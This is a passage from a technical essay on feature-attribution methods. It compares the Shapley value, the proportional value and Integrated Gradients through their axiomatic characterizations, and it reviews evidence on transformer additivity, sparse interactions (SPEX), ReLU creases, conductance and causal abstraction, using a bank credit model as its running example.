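The first two rows describe the bank's own network with one input fixed, so the applicant can hardly dismiss them as being about other models. Computing the Shapley value requires running the network this way. The third row is easier to dismiss, since nobody uses $3x_1x_2$ to score applicants.

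That row determines the result. Income alone is worth twice as much as the record alone, so one might also give it two thirds of the joint 3 points, which makes the totals $(4,2)$. This is the proportional Shapley value, which *The proportional Shapley value and an application* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2016) defines for games in which the amounts players earn alone are all positive or all negative. It is efficient and treats interchangeable players equally, but it isn't linear.

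In one of their examples, farmers pool their land. Suppose two farmers own two hectares and one hectare, and each hectare produces one tonne if they work separately and two if they work together. They produce 2 and 1 tonnes alone and 6 together, the same game as the bank's. The proportional value gives them 4 and 2 tonnes, in proportion to their land. I find this at least as reasonable for the farmers as 3.5 and 2.5. Neyman's theorem excludes the proportional value by requiring equal division of $3x_1x_2$ considered by itself, where neither feature has any effect alone.

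Neyman shows that another axiom, strong positivity, can replace additivity, so rejecting additivity isn't enough to avoid his conclusion. Pintér describes the version with strong positivity as using the strong monotonicity from Young's theorem. But both versions concern games, so they assume that only the network's values at the corners matter. For $x_1^2x_2$, holding either feature at 0 makes the network always 0, so the remaining piece is $x_1^2x_2$ itself, which is symmetric as a game but not as a function. IG can thus satisfy all four axioms for functions and still give $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$.

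### Characterizations that use one network

Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, describes a result of his own with Andreu Mas-Colell that doesn't even need the difference $3x_1x_2$. They assign each game a number $P$, called its potential, with $P=0$ when there are no players. A player's share is the amount by which $P$ falls when that player leaves, and the shares have to add up to the total:

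$$\sum_{i\in N}\big[P(N,v)-P(N\setminus\{i\},v)\big]=v(N).$$

This equation determines $P$ when applied to one game and its subgames, and the resulting shares are the Shapley value. For the bank's network, the potential is 2 with income alone and 1 with the record alone. With both features, the equation is $(P-1)+(P-2)=6$, so $P=4.5$ and the shares are 3.5 for income and 2.5 for the record.

The assumption that all the shares come from a single potential replaces linearity and symmetry. It implies that each feature's share falls by the same amount when the other is held at its baseline, a condition that one can judge directly. Here both lose 1.5, since income's share falls from 3.5 to 2 without the record, and the record's falls from 2.5 to 1 without income. In 1980, Roger Myerson used this condition, called *balanced contributions*, together with efficiency to characterize the Shapley value.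 Under the proportional value, income would lose 2 and the record 1. Béal and colleagues prove that if losses must be in proportion to what the players earn alone, the proportional value is the only efficient one.

IG has a potential too. For a smooth network $f$, look for a smooth function $F$ with $F(x')=0$ and

$$\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\,\partial_iF(x)=f(x)-f(x')\qquad\text{at every input }x.$$

Along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, this equation fixes the rate at which $F$ changes, so the only solution is

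$$F(x)=\int_0^1\frac{f(x'+t(x-x'))-f(x')}{t}\,dt.$$

Differentiating shows that the terms of the sum are the IG attributions. For $x_1^2x_2$ with a zero baseline, $F=\tfrac13x_1^2x_2$, so the attributions at the input $(1,1)$ are $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$.

The applicant's second premise is therefore false for all three methods, since each has a characterization that mentions only the network in question and versions of it with some inputs held fixed. But this doesn't help the applicant choose a method, because each characterization assumes a different idea of a fair share, and someone who cares about only one network can consistently adopt any of them.

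### Is linearity a reasonable demand?

The other answer to the applicant is that a method's treatment of other models does matter. Suppose a bank averages its network $f$ with a second model, $x_1+5x_2$. The proportional value gives $(4,2)$ for $f$ and $(1,5)$ for the second model, which average to $(2.5,3.5)$. Applied directly to the averaged model, $1.5x_1+3x_2+1.5x_1x_2$, it gives $(2,4)$. The bank could choose whichever explanation looked better. With a linear method, both calculations give the same answer. This is a good argument for a bank with several models to adopt a linear method, but an applicant scored by $f$ alone has no such averages to compare.

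Linearity can also apply within a single network. A classifier usually computes one score for each class, and someone may ask why it scored "cat" higher than "dog". Under linearity, each input feature's attribution for the difference between the two scores is its attribution for the "cat" score minus its attribution for the "dog" score, as one would expect. But the axiom doesn't relate these attributions to those for the *probability* of "cat", because that probability isn't a weighted sum of the scores.

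Sun and Sundararajan defend additivity for systems made up of independent sub-processes, such as an advertiser's spending on two kinds of ads. They argue that one should be able to analyse each sub-process separately and add the results, which is convincing when the sub-processes exist. But the uniqueness proofs apply additivity to every way of writing a function as a sum, including sums whose terms correspond to nothing inside the network.

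Hart interprets a player's value as an expectation before the game starts. If a coin toss decides which of two games is played, a player's value before the toss is the average of their values in the two games. This reasoning applies to a bank that assigns each applicant to one of two models at random. To justify linearity for a single model that averages the two models' scores, one also has to accept that a guaranteed score of 5 needs the same explanation as an even chance of 4 or 6.

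*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates linearity with data instead of models. In its example, the payoff of a set of features is how well a classifier fits the data, and a feature's value on two pooled datasets is the sum of its values on each. This holds if the classifiers stay the same and the payoff is based on total loss, but it can fail if the classifiers are retrained on the pooled data. Suppose the label equals a yes-or-no feature in one dataset and is its opposite in another of the same size. The feature predicts the label perfectly in each dataset but is useless in the pooled one. The pooled game is then not the sum of the other two, so this doesn't violate additivity.

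Linearity is about adding models, and it allows features to interact. Its critics doubt that importance should be additive, and *Feature Importance* (2023) suggests that we might expect it not to be when features interact, but the requirement that the attributions of $x_1x_2$ sum to 1 comes from completeness. *Feature Importance* also asks why axioms about the importance of features in a full model should refer to all its submodels. This is a better objection, and it also applies to Neyman's theorem and to the potential.

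Some strange results that people might blame on linearity come from other axioms. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero. At the input $(0.1,10)$ its output is 1, and SHAP gives each feature $\tfrac12$, although one value is 100 times the other. Knowing only one feature leaves the expected output at zero, so symmetry and completeness force this answer without linearity.

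Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen use toy examples in *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) to argue that the axioms can work against choosing good features. Suppose either of two identical features explains 60% of the variation in the data, and a third explains the other 40%. The Shapley values are 30, 30 and 40, so the third feature ranks first, although either of the others would be a better choice for a model with only one feature. This ranking doesn't depend on linearity either. The third feature adds 40 points whichever other features are in the model, and any rule that gives it 40 and treats identical features equally has the same result. Feature selection does involve training models on subsets of the features, so the applicant's objection to axioms about other models is weak there.

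Completeness, dummy and symmetry alone would allow a rule that divides the change in output equally among all features that aren't dummies, even for a simple weighted sum of income and years in the job. Linearity excludes this rule, but so does separability, which makes such simple models a reason to accept separability. Linearity also requires the 3 joint points in $f$ to be divided without regard to the effects that income and the record each have alone, and people can reasonably disagree about this requirement.

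### What a characterization can recommend

Anyone who accepts the axioms in a characterization must accept the method, but the characterization gives no reason to accept the axioms. Sarpong and Commey conclude that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep, and that stating the axioms turns a dispute that experiments can't settle into a modelling decision. Someone explaining a single network still has to decide whether a method's failure on another model counts against its answer on this one.

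A result by Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) provides a test case. They keep efficiency, linearity and symmetry but weaken dummy. Adding a game to which a player contributes nothing may change that player's share, but the change may depend only on the total of the added game. These axioms allow every rule of the form

$$\alpha\cdot\text{Shapley value}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{equal division},$$

where $\alpha$ can be any real number. With $\alpha=2$, the bank's network gets $2\,(3.5,2.5)-(3,3)=(4,2)$. Nothing about these numbers looks wrong. But for the model $x_1$, the same rule gives $(1.5,-0.5)$, so a feature that the model ignores gets a negative attribution.

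I think the applicant should care about this even though the bank doesn't use the model $x_1$. We test a thermometer in ice water because we know what it should read there, and if it fails, we have no reason to trust its other readings. Simple models with obvious answers test an attribution method in the same way. Failing the test discredits the method, but the attribution $(4,2)$ for the bank's network could still be justified by another method. The proportional value also gives $(4,2)$, and it gives each feature exactly its own effect whenever the features don't interact.

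This answers the applicant's third premise only for models where the right attribution is clear. There is no agreed answer against which to check an unequal division of $3x_1x_2$. A characterization can still help by reducing a disagreement about complicated models to one about simple ones. Béal and colleagues find a list of axioms that the Shapley value and the proportional value both satisfy, including efficiency and weak forms of linearity and consistency. Choosing between the two values in games of any size then only requires deciding how two players should divide what they gain by cooperating. The Shapley value divides this gain equally, and the proportional value divides it in the ratio of what the players earn alone. So someone who can choose between $(3.5,2.5)$ and $(4,2)$ for the bank's network, and is willing to apply the same principle to every pair, has also chosen a method for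 networks with a thousand features.

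## Whether trained networks meet the assumptions

Restricting the model class is useful only if the networks people want to explain belong to the smaller class. Researchers have looked for helpful properties in trained networks, such as additivity, few interactions, and smoothness.

### Additivity

Separability applies only to additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions. People also assume a model is additive when they read an attribution of 2 for a word as "without this word, the score would be 2 lower". Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can't compute such sums for texts of every length.

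Suppose an additive model of film reviews gives 1.5 points for each "perfect", so one copy scores 1.5 and three score 4.5. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into vectors, and its attention mechanism takes a weighted average of them, with weights that sum to 1. If all the tokens are the same, their vectors are too, so the average is the same for one copy as for three. The rest of the layer then produces the same output, and because the next layer again receives identical vectors, this holds for any number of layers. A transformer therefore cannot match the additive model's scores. The only additive functions it can represent are constants and functions of the first token.

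The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which mark each token's place in the text and could in principle let a network count the copies. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't undo the averaging for all texts, and they tested this on standard models with positional embeddings. They generated texts of about 15 words from a ten-word vocabulary and drew labels whose log odds were the sum of fixed word weights. After training on these texts, BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 gave almost the same output however often "perfect" was repeated, while a simple fully connected network learned the sums fairly well.

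SHAP gave each "perfect" more than its true weight of 1.5 in short texts and less in long ones. This is expected if $n$ copies raise the output by the same amount $c$, whatever $n$ is, because completeness and symmetry then give each copy $c/n$. So SHAP described the trained model correctly, but it would mislead a user who hoped to learn the rule behind the data.

The impossibility depends on allowing texts of different lengths. Many attribution methods replace a word with a filler token instead of deleting it, which keeps the length fixed at $n$. A transformer can then be additive, by attending equally to every token and multiplying the average by $n$ at the end. Separability is therefore nearly vacuous for transformers only when the texts can vary in length.

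As an alternative to additive explanations, Leemann and colleagues propose a model called SLALOM, which gives each token $t$ a value $v(t)$ and an importance $s(t)$. The log odds for a text are

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

Suppose "perfect" has value 2 and $e^s=3$, while "boring" has value −2 and $e^s=1$. The output for both words together is $(3\cdot2-2)/4=1$. If "the" has value 0 and $e^s=1$, adding it to "perfect" lowers the output from 2 to 1.5, so "the" isn't a dummy even though it has no sentiment of its own.

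Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and used the explanations to predict the change in output. SLALOM's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than the next best method's. But on a standard test that uses only the ranking of the tokens, SHAP did as well as a linearized version of SLALOM. Wrongly assuming additivity seems to distort the predicted effect sizes more than the ranking.

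### Few interactions

A weaker assumption is that features interact, but only in a few small groups. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, "never" and "fails" are negative separately and positive together. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, look for such groups in language models. They record the output $f(S)$ when the words in $S$ are masked, and expand it as

$$f(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

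Every function of the masks has an expansion of this kind with $2^n$ coefficients, so experiments have to test how much of the output a short expansion can reproduce. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large, and finds them with masks based on error-correcting codes. Kang and colleagues then test the expansion on 10,000 random masks of the same text. They measure $R^2$, the share of the variation in output that the expansion reproduces. It is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average.

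| Task and length of text | Coefficients used by SPEX | $R^2$, SPEX | $R^2$, best additive method | $R^2$, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions about a paragraph, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Questions about a paragraph, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
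| Questions about several articles, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

The tests on film reviews used DistilBERT and the tests on questions used Llama-3.2-3B, both small models by current standards. The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence for sparsity, because SPEX used on average 37% of all possible coefficients in that row. For long reviews, it used a tiny fraction of the possible coefficients and still reproduced 71% of the variation. For questions about a paragraph, it left over 40% of the variation unexplained in both rows.

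SHAP's poor scores are partly due to the test. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every possible number of remaining words, whereas a random mask of a 1,000-word review almost always leaves between 450 and 550. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are only meant to sum to the output for the unmasked text. Because the random masks remove about half the words, a high $R^2$ for SPEX doesn't show that its expansion is accurate when only two or three words are missing, the case users often care about.

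Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that when a group of inputs had one of the largest interaction coefficients, the same was usually true after removing one member from the group. This held more than 80% of the time in film reviews and image captions. They used this pattern to match SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the queries, and roughly 200 coefficients were enough. Their method depends on the pattern holding, since it did poorly on artificial functions made of ten five-way interactions with no smaller interactions inside them.

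They also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, switching off random subsets of the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers and measuring the model's accuracy on history questions. In deeper layers, interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in accuracy, so a method that adds up the effects of single heads is less reliable there.

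### Why might interactions be sparse?

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that a network has relatively few interactions under three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than a certain number of features.
- On average, the network's confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible.
- The confidence doesn't fall too much when part of the input is hidden.

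They argue that these conditions depend more on the task than on the architecture, because a classifier that must recognize partly hidden objects should meet them. In OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, they found that interactions among many words were usually close to zero. An earlier paper, *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), reported only about 20 to 80 salient interactions for each input.

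These interactions are the weights $c_T$ of the unanimity games in Shapley's proof. Together they reproduce any network's output exactly on every masked input, so only the small number of salient ones is evidence of structure. That number depends on the threshold, which Ren and colleagues set at 5% of the largest interaction. With ten features there are 1,023 possible interactions, and 1,000 of them at 4% each would fall below the threshold but could add up to 40 times the largest. The $R^2$ of a short expansion is better evidence because it reflects the combined effect of all the omitted interactions.

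The number of interactions also depends on the expansion used to count them. The product of ten yes-or-no features is a single unanimity game, but it takes 1,024 coefficients in the expansion that SPEX uses. A function of the same ten features that outputs 1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of them is present takes one coefficient in that expansion and 1,023 unanimity games. "Networks with few interactions" can therefore refer to quite different model classes.

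Shapley's theorem still holds for sparse models if we measure sparsity by the number of unanimity games. A game made of at most 200 of them can be built by adding one at a time without exceeding 200, so the class contains every game his proof needs. But the impossibility theorem about local behaviour still applies to attributions for sparse models, because the rising and falling models $f_\uparrow$ and $f_\downarrow$ each use only one feature. IG and the Shapley value can also disagree on a sparse model. The function $x_1^{100}x_2$ has a single interaction at the corners of the box, and the two methods divide it very differently.

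### Creases and completeness errors

For ReLU networks, the repaired theorem about path methods assumes that almost none of the paths run along creases. Lundstrom and colleagues don't measure how often this holds in trained networks. The creases consist of finitely many flat pieces, and a straight path can run along one only if the baseline and the input both lie in the plane of that piece. This would have probability zero if baselines and inputs came from a continuous distribution. It is more likely with real images because patches of uniform colour create ties, but adding a little random noise to the baseline would usually break them.

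Many language models, such as BERT and GPT-2, avoid the problem because their activation functions are smooth. These two use GELU, which is similar to ReLU but smooth. IG is then defined for every baseline and input, though the slope may still change abruptly along the path.

In practice, software approximates IG's integral by averaging the gradient at $m$ points, so the attributions may not sum exactly to the change in output. For a ReLU network, the output changes at a constant rate along the path except for jumps $J_1,J_2,\dots$ in that rate where the path crosses a crease. If the $m$ points are the midpoints of equal steps, then

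$$\Big|\sum_iA_i-\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)\Big|\le\frac1{2m}\sum_k|J_k|.$$

For $f(z)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-z)$ on the path from 0 to 2, the derivative with respect to the fraction of the path covered jumps once, from 2 to 0, so five points give an error of at most 0.2. The computed attribution is 0.8 instead of 1. With 300 points, the error is at most 0.0034. A deep network's gradient may jump thousands of times on one path, so the number of points needed depends on the total size of the jumps.

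The difference between the sum of the attributions and the change in output measures this error. A large error shows that the software used too few points, but the path may run along creases even when the error is small. If a ReLU unit stays at its crease, its input is constant along the path, so it adds nothing to the rate of change, whatever slope the software assigns to it. This is why the two implementations of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ gave opposite attributions, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, that both had the correct sum.

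A theorem about smooth functions can apply to a smoothed ReLU network without being informative. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending their theorem about gradients times inputs to ReLU networks by smoothing the networks. However, their bound on the remainder is proportional to the model's maximum curvature, which grows without limit as the smoothed network approaches one with a crease.

### What a test can establish

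An architecture can rule out a property. For example, transformers cannot be additive on texts of every length. But an architecture rarely guarantees a property unless engineers designed it to, because a large ReLU network can compute almost any function, including $f_\uparrow$ and $f_\downarrow$. The function a network computes depends on its training, so evidence about its properties has to come from the trained network.

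For a ten-word text, we can run the model on all 1,024 masks and learn the whole game. A 1,000-word text has about $10^{301}$ masks, so we can only sample them. If a property holds on 10,000 random masks, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 0.03% of all masks. This bound applies only to that text and that way of masking. The 0.03% could include every mask that leaves the text nearly complete, since random sampling almost never picks those.

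For some methods, a network only needs to be approximately in the assumed class. If two models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every corner of the box, their single-baseline Shapley values differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, because each marginal contribution is a difference between two outputs. An expansion therefore gives accurate Shapley values if it is accurate for every mask, but may not if it is accurate only on average over random masks. IG can differ greatly even between models whose outputs are close everywhere.

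The evidence for sparse interactions also comes from a narrow range of inputs. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. SPEX recovers many of the passages that people marked as necessary for answering a question, but those annotations only list the passages, so they can't confirm that SPEX found the right combinations.

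### Attribution through a hidden layer

Researchers also attribute outputs to units inside a network. Let $H$ be the part of the network that computes a hidden layer from the input, and $G$ the part that computes the output from that layer. As the input moves along IG's straight line $\gamma$, the hidden layer moves along the curve $H(\gamma(t))$. The *conductance* of hidden unit $j$ is its attribution along this curve:

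$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\big(H(\gamma(t))\big)\,\frac{d}{dt}H_j(\gamma(t))\,dt.$$

The conductances of a layer's units sum to the change in the network's output. But a hidden unit's activation can rise and then fall while the input moves steadily in one direction, so the path of the layer's activations may not be monotone. The repaired theorem allows only averages over monotone paths. Lundstrom and colleagues see conductance as a sign that non-monotone paths can be useful too.

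For example, suppose a network has one input $z$ and two hidden values, and its output is the product of the hidden values. The hidden values change at a constant rate between the rows of the table.

| $z$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output $h_1h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With baseline 0 and input 3, the conductances are $(1,-1)$, because the output rises by 1 when $h_1$ rises and falls by 1 when $h_2$ falls. These values fairly describe the changes along the way. But $h_2$ starts and ends at the same value, and the product never falls on a monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, so the −1 violates NDP.

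One could instead apply IG to $G$ alone, along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$. The theorem covers this path, and both attributions are zero. But the line passes through $(\tfrac12,0)$, which no input produces, since $h_2=1$ whenever $h_1=\tfrac12$. So the user has to choose between a path of states that inputs produce and a path that the theorem covers.

Conductance can be useful even without the theorem. Lundstrom and colleagues switched off units in a convolutional layer of ResNet-152, an image classifier. Accuracy fell quickly when they started with the units of highest average conductance, and it held up better when they started with the lowest than when they used a random order. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference.

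They also ranked units by their contribution to IG's attributions on one traffic light in an image. Switching off the top 1% moved the attributions to a second traffic light, while the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. The units were clearly connected with the first light, but the classification didn't depend on them.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers use other interpretability methods to try to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. In *causal abstraction*, they look for a map between the network's hidden activations and the algorithm's intermediate variables. To test the map with an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs, replace the part of one run's activations that supposedly holds a variable with the corresponding part from the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

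Most papers allow only linear maps from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different hidden activations and that the later layers can produce every output. The activations then identify the input, so a flexible enough map can rearrange them to fit whatever variables the algorithm uses.

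Suppose a bank's network approves only applicants with both a steady income and a clean record, and its hidden layer has a different activation for each of the four kinds of applicant. One algorithm checks the income and then the record. Another checks whether the applicant has both or neither, and then whether the income is steady. Both make the same decisions as the network. In each algorithm, the two answers together identify the kind of applicant, so we can label the four activations with either algorithm's pair of answers. Replacing one answer then always gives the activation for one of the four kinds of applicant, and the network and the algorithm agree on all four. Both algorithms therefore pass every test if the maps are unrestricted.

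If the hidden activations are just $x_1$ and $x_2$, no linear map produces a coordinate that is 1 when the features are equal and 0 when they differ. Allowing only linear maps therefore favours the first algorithm. But this conclusion depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some networks store some of it non-linearly.

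Their experiments show that this problem also occurs in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. When the maps were flexible, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task in 100% of the interventions. The smallest trained Pythia models also matched it, although they can't do the task.

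In an attribution theorem, the method has to satisfy the axioms for every model in the class, so enlarging the class makes them harder to satisfy. Enlarging the class of maps has the opposite effect. An algorithm needs only one map that works, so a match becomes easier to find and less informative.

Sutter and colleagues also found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. Researchers could therefore compare a trained network with an untrained copy, using the same class of maps for both. If both networks match the algorithm equally well, the match is not evidence that the trained network learned the algorithm.
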